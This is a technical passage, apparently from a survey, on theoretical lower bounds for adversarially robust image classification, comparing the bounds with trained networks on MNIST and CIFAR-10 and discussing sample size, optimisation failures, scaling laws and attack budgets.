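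minimum expected robust risk = Pr[T ≥ 0 and V ∈ ρT·B + ερ·K], with ρ² = m(m + n)/n

Here V is a standard normal vector, T is an independent standard normal number, B is the ℓ2 unit ball and K is the attacker's unit ball. The vector V/ρ has the same distribution as μ̂. The condition on V and T means that the attacker can bring μ̂ to within a distance T of the origin. For a given μ̂, this happens with probability Q(α*).

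The published proof assumes that the next example has unit variance around μ̂. This omits the learner's remaining uncertainty about μ, which adds 1/(m + n) to the variance of each coordinate. Including this term changes the factor in front of T from ρ to √(m(m + n + 1)/n). The change is small when m + n is large.

Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and m = 25, so that a typical coordinate of μ has size 0.2, and an ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 0.1. For anyone who knows μ, α* is about 13 and the robust risk is practically zero. One example is enough to bring the expected error without an attack below 0.01%. The minimum expected robust risk, with the corrected factor, is much higher at first:

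| Training examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum expected robust risk | 43% | 23% | 9% | 0.8% | below 0.001% |

A matching bound does not include this cost. It is zero for these tiny samples, and so, very nearly, is R*.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already studied this problem for ℓ∞ attackers. In their units, the mean has length about √d in d dimensions, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). One example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For a robust error of at most 1%, a linear classifier based on the sample mean needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, except at very small budgets. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2. Rescaling the noise to unit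 variance turns ε²√d into ε²d, up to a constant, the form Bhagoji and colleagues use.

The two bounds differ by a factor of log d. The lower bound counts only the cases in which the attacker can erase μ̂ completely (V ∈ ερ·K). The exact formula also includes cases in which the attacked classes remain distinguishable but overlap because of the noise, which closes the gap. When d is large and the budget is fixed in the units of Schmidt and colleagues, the formula places the transition near the lower bound. The optimal learner needs fewer examples than the sample mean because it ignores the coordinates of μ̂ that the attacker could erase.

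The number of examples needed for robust learning also depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is −1 or +1 and agrees only slightly more often than not with a pattern for its class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to −1 or +1 undoes every perturbation with ℓ∞ norm below 1, so a single example is enough for robustness too. Such perturbations cannot make two different inputs identical, so they create no new conflicts and do not raise R*. Schmidt and colleagues chose this model because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and they found that adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training.

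### Central limit theorems

Kim and Kwon, in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how the sample optimum varies from one sample to another. As in their uniqueness theorem, the attacker pays a smooth cost such as (d/ε)^p instead of having a fixed budget, and the risk is the classifier's loss minus this cost. If the optimal potentials for the population are unique, then for large n

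√n · (R*(P_n) − E[R*(P_n)]) is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance Var(g_y(x))

where g_y(x) is the potential of a random labelled example. The proof replaces one example in the sample and shows that the optimum changes by about 1/n times the difference between the old and new potentials. The sample optimum therefore fluctuates like an average of n independent terms. Since potentials lie between 0 and 1, its standard error is at most about 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 examples.

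The theorem is centred on the expected sample value, not on R*(P). Kim and Kwon note the resulting potential bias, which is the downward bias derived above. A confidence interval from the theorem could therefore be narrow and still lie far below the population optimum.

Uniqueness matters because optimal potentials with the same average can have different variances. Kim and Kwon's theorem guarantees uniqueness for two classes when its conditions hold, but for more classes they assume it.

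Their second theorem removes the bias by adding random noise to both the sample and the population. The difference between the two smoothed optima, multiplied by √n, is then approximately normal with mean 0. Its variance equals the variance of the noise-averaged potential. The noise needs a sufficiently smooth density, such as a Gaussian, and the data must not have heavy tails. The result concerns the risk on noisy images, as do the bounds that Pydi and Jog computed for Gaussian mixtures.

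The theorem applies as n grows in a fixed dimension, and it can require an enormous n. In the 1,000-dimensional example, adding noise with identity covariance gives the population a Bayes error of 7.9% even without an attack. Adding the same noise to a few thousand sampled points produces clouds that barely overlap, because the points are still about 45 apart. The optimum for the smoothed sample is therefore practically zero, and it falls short of the population value by many times 1/√n.

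Neither theorem covers an attacker with a fixed budget. Smooth costs make the potentials Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. The potentials are therefore stable when the data change slightly. With a fixed budget, an arbitrarily small shift in the data can make R* jump, as in the earlier three-class example. Kim and Kwon observe that as distributions converge, their optimal risks may settle below the risk of the limit but not above it. The inequality for E[R*(P_n)] and the Hoeffding correction still apply to fixed budgets because they don't require smoothness.

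### How the error shrinks with dimension

Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse a classifier that is optimal for the sample can be on the population than the best classifier for the population. The excess risk is at most a constant, which depends on the attack cost, times the 1-Wasserstein distance between P_n and P. In this distance, changing an example's label costs 1. If the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk shrinks at least as fast as:

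| Dimension d of the input | Rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) · √log(1 + n) |
| 3 or more | n^(−1/d) |

The same argument bounds the downward bias of the sample value by half as much.

The last rate is useless for images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 brightness values each, so n^(−1/d) is 0.996, and halving it would take 2^3,072 times as many images. For data in a bounded region, Kim and Kwon can replace d with any number greater than both 2 and the distribution's intrinsic dimension. If that number were 20, the factor for 50,000 images would be 0.58, and halving it would take about a million times as many. These rates are worst-case guarantees, so the error on a particular distribution may shrink much faster.

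### Estimates based on Bayes error

Another way to draw conclusions about the whole distribution is to fit a density to the data and analyse that density. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) does this for certified robust accuracy, the share of examples on which a verification method proves that no allowed perturbation causes an error. The estimated upper limit for CIFAR-10 is 67.49%, while the best method achieved 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023.

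Their analysis spreads each example uniformly over its neighbourhood and examines the Bayes error of the resulting distribution, which they prove is never lower than the original Bayes error. Moving each example to a random point in its neighbourhood is a legitimate attack, so this Bayes error is a lower bound on R*. But the bound can be very weak, because a random move rarely goes in a harmful direction. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the Bayes error rises only from 2.28% to 2.30%, while R* is 50%.

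Zhang and Sun also derive larger limits, but these do not bound R* in general. One uses a stricter definition of robustness, under which no classifier is robust at an input that could belong to more than one class. For ten classes, the unavoidable error under this definition is at least 10/9 of the Bayes error. For two Gaussian classes, it is 100%, because every input could belong to either class. Yet a classifier that always gives the same answer is correct on half of the examples under any attack.

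The other limit is meant for the usual definition. It takes the Bayes classifier for the spread-out distribution, counts all inputs within ε of its boundary as errors, and adds the Bayes error elsewhere. But another classifier might have a better-placed boundary or none at all. For two equally likely normal classes on a line with means 1 and −1, variance 1 and ε = 2, the formula gives an error of at least 71%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust risk of 50%.

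*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the approach to a weaker requirement that lets a classifier err on a small fraction of each neighbourhood. The error of the best decision rule is then at least the Bayes error for ordinary robustness in a much smaller neighbourhood.

For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun fit the densities by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each training image and adds up the bumps. In this simple generative model, the overlap between classes depends on the width of the bumps. If the bumps are very narrow, classes whose images are far apart hardly overlap and the estimated error is close to zero, like the matching bound, whereas very wide bumps make all classes look alike. The 67.49% therefore depends on both the images and the fitted density, and it lacks the one-sided guarantee that a matching bound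 has for the population.

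## How far trained networks are from the bounds, and why

The gap of a trained network is its robust risk minus the lower bound for the same data, budget and loss. Nobody can compute the robust risk of a large network exactly, but attacks and verification methods enclose it:

error under an attack ≤ R(h, ε) ≤ certified error

Attacks can miss errors, as they did for defences that were later broken. A verification method may overcount errors, because it includes every image for which it fails to prove robustness, even if no perturbation of that image fools the network. Most published gaps rely on attacks, so they may be too small.

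The bound can also show that an attack is weak. On the MNIST training images of the digits 1, 4 and 7, no classifier has a robust error below 0.2587 at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5. If an attack with that budget gives a lower error rate on the same images, it has missed some adversarial examples.

### Comparisons on training images

In the cleanest comparisons, researchers attack a network on the same training images they used to compute the bound. Bhagoji and colleagues did this for two classes in 2019, and Dai and colleagues did it for three classes in 2023, both with ℓ2 attackers.

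| Classes | Images per class | Network | Training | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 7 | 2,000 | 3-layer convolutional | PGD, 12 epochs | PGD |
| Fashion-MNIST, dresses and sneakers | 2,000 | 3-layer convolutional | PGD, 12 epochs | PGD |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | 2,000 | ResNet-18 | PGD, 200 epochs | PGD |
| MNIST, 1, 4 and 7 | 1,000 | small convolutional | TRADES, 20 epochs | APGD-CE |
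| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes, birds and ships | 1,000 | WRN-28-10 | TRADES, 100 epochs | APGD-CE |

PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the network's loss and moves it back into the ball of radius ε whenever it leaves. APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, is part of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. In PGD training, the network is trained on images that PGD has altered. TRADES instead uses the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows with how much an attack changes the network's output.

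Without an attack, the two-class networks were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues found that under attack, the gap between the networks and the bounds widened as the attack budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

They believe that training fails because, at these budgets, the attack brings a large fraction of the images close to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this can only be true of the particular boundary the network learned. The bound for the full CIFAR-10 training set is still 0 at a budget of 2, so practically every cat is more than 4 away from every horse. At a budget of 1.5, the attacker can move each image by up to 1.5, which still leaves a gap of more than 1 for a boundary to pass through, so conflicts between the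 images don't explain the failure.

With three classes, the gap was larger. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues could not get the error much below 0.6 with TRADES at a budget where the optimum is near 0. A classifier that always predicts the same class has an error of 0.67. PGD training did worse than TRADES on MNIST and failed to fit the CIFAR-10 images at any budget they tested.

Dai and colleagues conclude that robust training works less well when there are more classes. But the two experiments also differed in their networks, training methods, attacks and image classes. In addition, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 1/2 with two equally likely classes, 2/3 with three and 9/10 with ten, so the same total failure to learn produces a larger gap when there are more classes.

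For all ten classes, the optimal robust risk R* lies between the truncated bound and the Caro–Wei upper bound. The trained networks' errors are far above the upper bound on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, including at small budgets. The conflicts that truncation omits therefore cannot account for the gap.

Dai and colleagues also looked up the best certified models on a leaderboard. At all four budgets, they report an optimal loss of 0.

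| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Verification methods can fail to prove robustness that the networks have, and these differences overstate the gap by that amount. Leaderboards also normally score models on test images, while the bounds are for training images.

### The gap in cross-entropy

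Networks are trained to minimise cross-entropy rather than the error rate, which might explain part of the gap. In their 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the cross-entropy of robustly trained two-class networks with its own lower bound. The networks came close to this bound, and the remaining gap grew at larger budgets but was much smaller than the gap in the error rate. Bhagoji and colleagues infer that the choice of loss contributes to the error-rate gap but is not its only cause.

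The two gaps are in different units, but a simple inequality connects them. A network that picks its most probable label makes an error only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2. Each error therefore adds at least log 2 to the total cross-entropy, so

error rate ≤ cross-entropy / log 2, or about 1.44 × cross-entropy

If there are no conflicts, both lower bounds are 0, and the gap in the error rate is at most 1.44 times the gap in cross-entropy. If a network's error-rate gap is much larger than that, some of the images must be in conflict.

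When conflicts exist, a network can have a large gap in error rate despite having almost no gap in cross-entropy, as the nearly undecided classifier does in the example with points at 0, 4, 5 and 9. A small gap in cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence that a network is close to the best achievable error rate.

A cross-entropy gap also depends on which bound one subtracts. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a budget of 4, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 1/3 has a gap of 0.57 with the bound −log(1 − R*) and 0.53 with the sharper bound 2 log 2 · R*.

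### Scores on the standard benchmark

Researchers usually compare defences on the CIFAR-10 test images, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack.

At the ℓ∞ budget, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.7% accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75.3% by removing small variations from the features of an already trained network. At the ℓ2 budget, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached about 85% by training on images from a diffusion model.

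The bound for the CIFAR-10 training set is 0 at both budgets. It should also be about 0 for the smaller test set, because the expected bound never falls as a sample grows. The gap between these networks and the bound is therefore their whole robust error, about 25% at the ℓ∞ budget and 15% at the ℓ2 budget.

This gap mixes two kinds of failure. With the bound computed on the training images,

test error − bound = (training error − bound) + (test error − training error)

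The first difference on the right measures how badly the network fits the training images, and the second measures how much worse it does on new ones. Which is larger depends on the budget. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that during long training at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the robust error on training images keeps falling while the robust error on test images starts to rise. At this budget the network can fit its training images, and the main difficulty is generalising. In the three-class experiments of Dai and colleagues, which used larger ℓ2 budgets, the network failed to fit a training set of only 3,000 images.

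### Too few training images

More data can improve generalisation. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a learner needs far more examples for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy, even though R* is practically zero. The success of generated training images on CIFAR-10 suggests that a shortage of data also limits robust accuracy on photographs.

A shortage of data cannot explain a gap on the training images, because fewer images are easier to fit and the bound already accounts for which images are in the set. Dai and colleagues list more data among the possible remedies for the gap, but at the budgets where training fails to converge, more images would not by themselves help a network fit the ones it already has.

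### Limits of architecture and features

The bound allows every measurable classifier, and a network of a given size can represent only some of them. García Trillos and colleagues suggest that this makes little difference for modern networks with billions of parameters. For an ℓ∞ attacker, one can write down a network that attains a bound of zero. Suppose no two training images of different classes are in conflict. For each training image x, let

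s_x(x′) = Σ_j [max(x′_j − x_j − ε, 0) + max(x_j − ε − x′_j, 0)]

where j runs over the brightness values. This sum is 0 exactly when x′ lies in N(x). The score of a class at x′ is then the sum of max(1 − M·s_x(x′), 0) over all training images x of that class. If the constant M is large enough, every attacked training image gets a score of at least 1 for its own class and 0 for all the others.

The maxima are ordinary ReLU units, the most common building block of neural networks. The first layer needs two for every brightness value of every training image, or about 307 million for CIFAR-10. That is large but still practical to compute, and a cleverer construction might need far fewer. The gap on training images therefore does not come from a general inability of neural networks to represent a good enough function.

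A particular architecture may still be too small or have the wrong structure. In their 2021 experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the choice of architecture helped networks approach the cross-entropy bound, while the activation function hardly mattered. Dai and colleagues trained three sizes of WRN, a widely used family of image networks, on aeroplanes, birds and ships. Larger networks had lower training error at a budget of 1, where the optimum is 0. At larger budgets, this advantage generally disappeared and the errors were close to those of random guessing. Since training failed for all three sizes at those budgets, the result does not show whether a larger network could represent a better classifier.

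The early layers of a network may also discard information that a robust classifier needs. Suppose these layers turn an image x into features φ(x), and the later layers receive only those features. If an attacker can alter two images from different classes so that their features are identical, the network will misclassify at least one of them, whatever its later layers are. For example, if φ adds the brightness of two pixels, the images (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same feature even without an attack, although an attacker would need an ℓ∞ budget of at least 0.5 to make the images themselves identical.

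Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Robustness of Fixed Feature Extractors to Test-time Adversaries*, turn this idea into a bound by searching for such collisions, building a conflict graph from them and finding a largest matching. The bound never exceeds the optimal risk for the given early layers, even if the search misses some collisions. When it is well above the ordinary bound, the early layers cause part of the gap, and retraining only the later layers cannot remove that part.

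### Failures of optimisation

Adversarial training alternates between an attack on the current network and a step that lowers the loss on the attacked images. With a deep network, the attack may find only a weak perturbation, and training may reach a network that small changes cannot improve. One possible outcome is a network that gives every class the same probability, because its loss does not depend on the attack.

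The experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that optimisation is one cause of the gap at large ℓ2 budgets. The images are far enough apart to allow a lower error, and similar networks fit the same data when there is no attack, yet training against the attack ends with an error close to that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has shown that the same architecture could do well with different weights.

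Removing the images that are impossible to protect did not solve the convergence problem when Dai and colleagues tried it on the three CIFAR-10 classes at a budget of 3. They solved the linear program for R*, dropped every image whose optimal correct-classification probability q_v was below 1, and trained on the rest. The robust error on the full training set was 0.64, compared with 0.57 when they kept all the images. Both figures include the dropped images, so some of the increase may come from images the network no longer saw in training.

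A gentler way to use the same solution is to train the network on soft labels, which are the optimal classifier's class probabilities for each image. An image without conflicts keeps its ordinary label, while an image in conflict may get a probability of 1/2 for each class. Bhagoji and colleagues tried this for two-class problems in 2021 and found that it improved convergence and generalisation at some budgets, so at least part of the gap at those budgets was due to how the networks were trained.

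### Computational hardness

A robust classifier might exist and be learnable from a reasonable number of examples, yet take too long to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that for some such classification tasks, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier in the statistical query model, where algorithms can only obtain approximate averages over the data.

Their result shows that such tasks exist, but it is unknown whether recognising photographs is one of them. The result also concerns classifiers that work on new examples. Building the ReLU network described above takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the dataset, so fitting the training images robustly is easy if the network can be chosen freely. Finding good weights for a network of fixed size could still be hard. Computational hardness could therefore explain the gap on test images, but it is a less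 convincing explanation for the failure to fit a few thousand training images.

### A bound that memorisation can reach

The ReLU network's robust error on the training set equals the bound, but the network acts as a lookup table. It gives a new photograph a score of 0 for every class unless the photograph is very close to a training image. If only such a classifier can reach the bound, a trained network's distance from the bound is weak evidence of how much better a useful classifier could be.

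Random labels make this objection precise. If the images in a dataset are all more than 2ε apart and we replace each label with one drawn at random from ten classes, there are still no conflicts, so the bound is 0. But the new labels are unrelated to the images, so every classifier errs on 90% of new examples, with or without an attack. The gap is therefore 0.9, and no defence could reduce it. The bound depends only on the distances between differently labelled images, so for these images it is 0 whether or not the labels can be learned.

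The objection applies to the gap on test images. On training images, memorising is allowed, so a lookup table would be enough, and a network that fails to fit them does worse than that table. This is the best argument for reading the gap as room for improvement. The failure to converge on cats and horses, at a budget where no cat and horse are in conflict, is a defect of the training method or the architecture, whatever R* is for the population. Fixing it might still help little on new images, as the results of Rice, Wong and Kolter suggest.

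A zero bound has sometimes correctly indicated room for improvement on new images too. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ bound for 3 and 7 stays at 0 almost until ε = 0.5. The rounding step that Schmidt and colleagues added to a network also helps on new digits, because the pixels in those digits are nearly black or nearly white as well. Photographs have many intermediate brightness values, and no equally simple rule is known for them.

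The gap of 15% to 25% on CIFAR-10 test images at the standard budgets therefore does not measure how much defences can still improve. Networks make few errors on clean CIFAR-10 images, so real labels are much easier to predict than random ones. But this shows only that R*(0) is small for the population, not how much the attacker adds to it.

### Scaling laws

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to extrapolate from trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of generated images. According to these laws, robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 grows slowly and levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues consider it impractical to improve much on their result of about 74% by scale alone.

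If the extrapolation is right, greater scale could in principle close about 16 percentage points of the 26-point gap by bringing the network to the plateau. Closing the other 10 points, between the plateau and the transport bound, would require a change of method.

The plateau describes one family of training methods, and a different method could have a different plateau, so it is not a lower bound on R*. Only the transport bound applies to every classifier. The curve beyond the largest trained networks is also a prediction. But the accuracies were measured on test images, so the plateau reflects generalisation, unlike the bound for the training set, and is the better guide to what present methods can achieve.

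### People as a reference

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. They attribute the human errors to invalid images, which the attack has changed so much that they no longer match their original labels.

This estimate does not bound R* in either direction. The attack was designed to fool the network, and an attack optimised against people might cause more errors, so human robust accuracy may be below 90%. A classifier may also be right where people are wrong. If an attacker makes a picture of a cat look like a dog, a classifier that still answers "cat" is correct under the convention that examples keep their original labels. This answer leads to errors on other examples only if pictures of real dogs can be turned into the same image.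 No pair of CIFAR-10 training images creates such a conflict at 8/255, but the population may well contain dogs that look like the altered cat. Invalid images are therefore a reason to suspect that R* is positive for the population, although the sample bound is 0.

### Budgets that change the picture

How much a perturbation changes what a person sees depends on how the attacker distributes the budget. The table shows how much each brightness value of a CIFAR-10 image changes when an ℓ2 attacker spreads the budget evenly, along with the errors reported above.

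| ℓ2 budget | Even change, in levels out of 255 | Bound, ten-class training set | Error of trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0 | about 15% (ten classes, test images, attack) |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0 | 60% (ten classes, certified) |
| 2 | 9.2 | 0 | 80% (ten classes, certified) |
| 3 | 13.8 | – | 57% (three classes, training images, attack) |

An attacker who spreads a budget of 3 evenly over the image makes a slight change of 14 levels to each value. Concentrating the budget on a square of 8 by 8 pixels changes each of the square's 192 values by 55 levels, which might be enough to alter an animal's head. On MNIST, the same budget can turn nine pixels from black to white, and a few pixels can close the top of a 4 so that it resembles a 9.

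With an ℓ2 budget of about 2.6, an attacker can typically turn either a 9 or the nearest image of another digit into the average of the two. A person cannot tell whether the average of a 4 and a 9 came from the 4 or the 9, so a defence with a high error at this budget is not necessarily bad.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggested in 2019 using the bound to judge whether a budget is large or small. García Trillos and colleagues propose using it to choose a budget for adversarial training, since training a network at every candidate budget takes a lot of computation. A high bound is a good reason to reject a budget, but a budget with a bound of 0 may still be too large, because people may lose track of an image's content long before two images in a dataset come into conflict. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ bound for cats and horses remains 0 up to a budget of 0.2. An attacker with that budget can change every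 brightness value by up to 51 levels in either direction, which is enough to fade the cat and draw a faint horse over it.

On MNIST, people and the optimal classifier can disagree. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker can dim the strokes of a 3 from 1 to 0.6 and draw a 7 over it at brightness 0.4. A person sees two overlapping digits of similar brightness, but a classifier that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 removes the 7 and restores the original 3.
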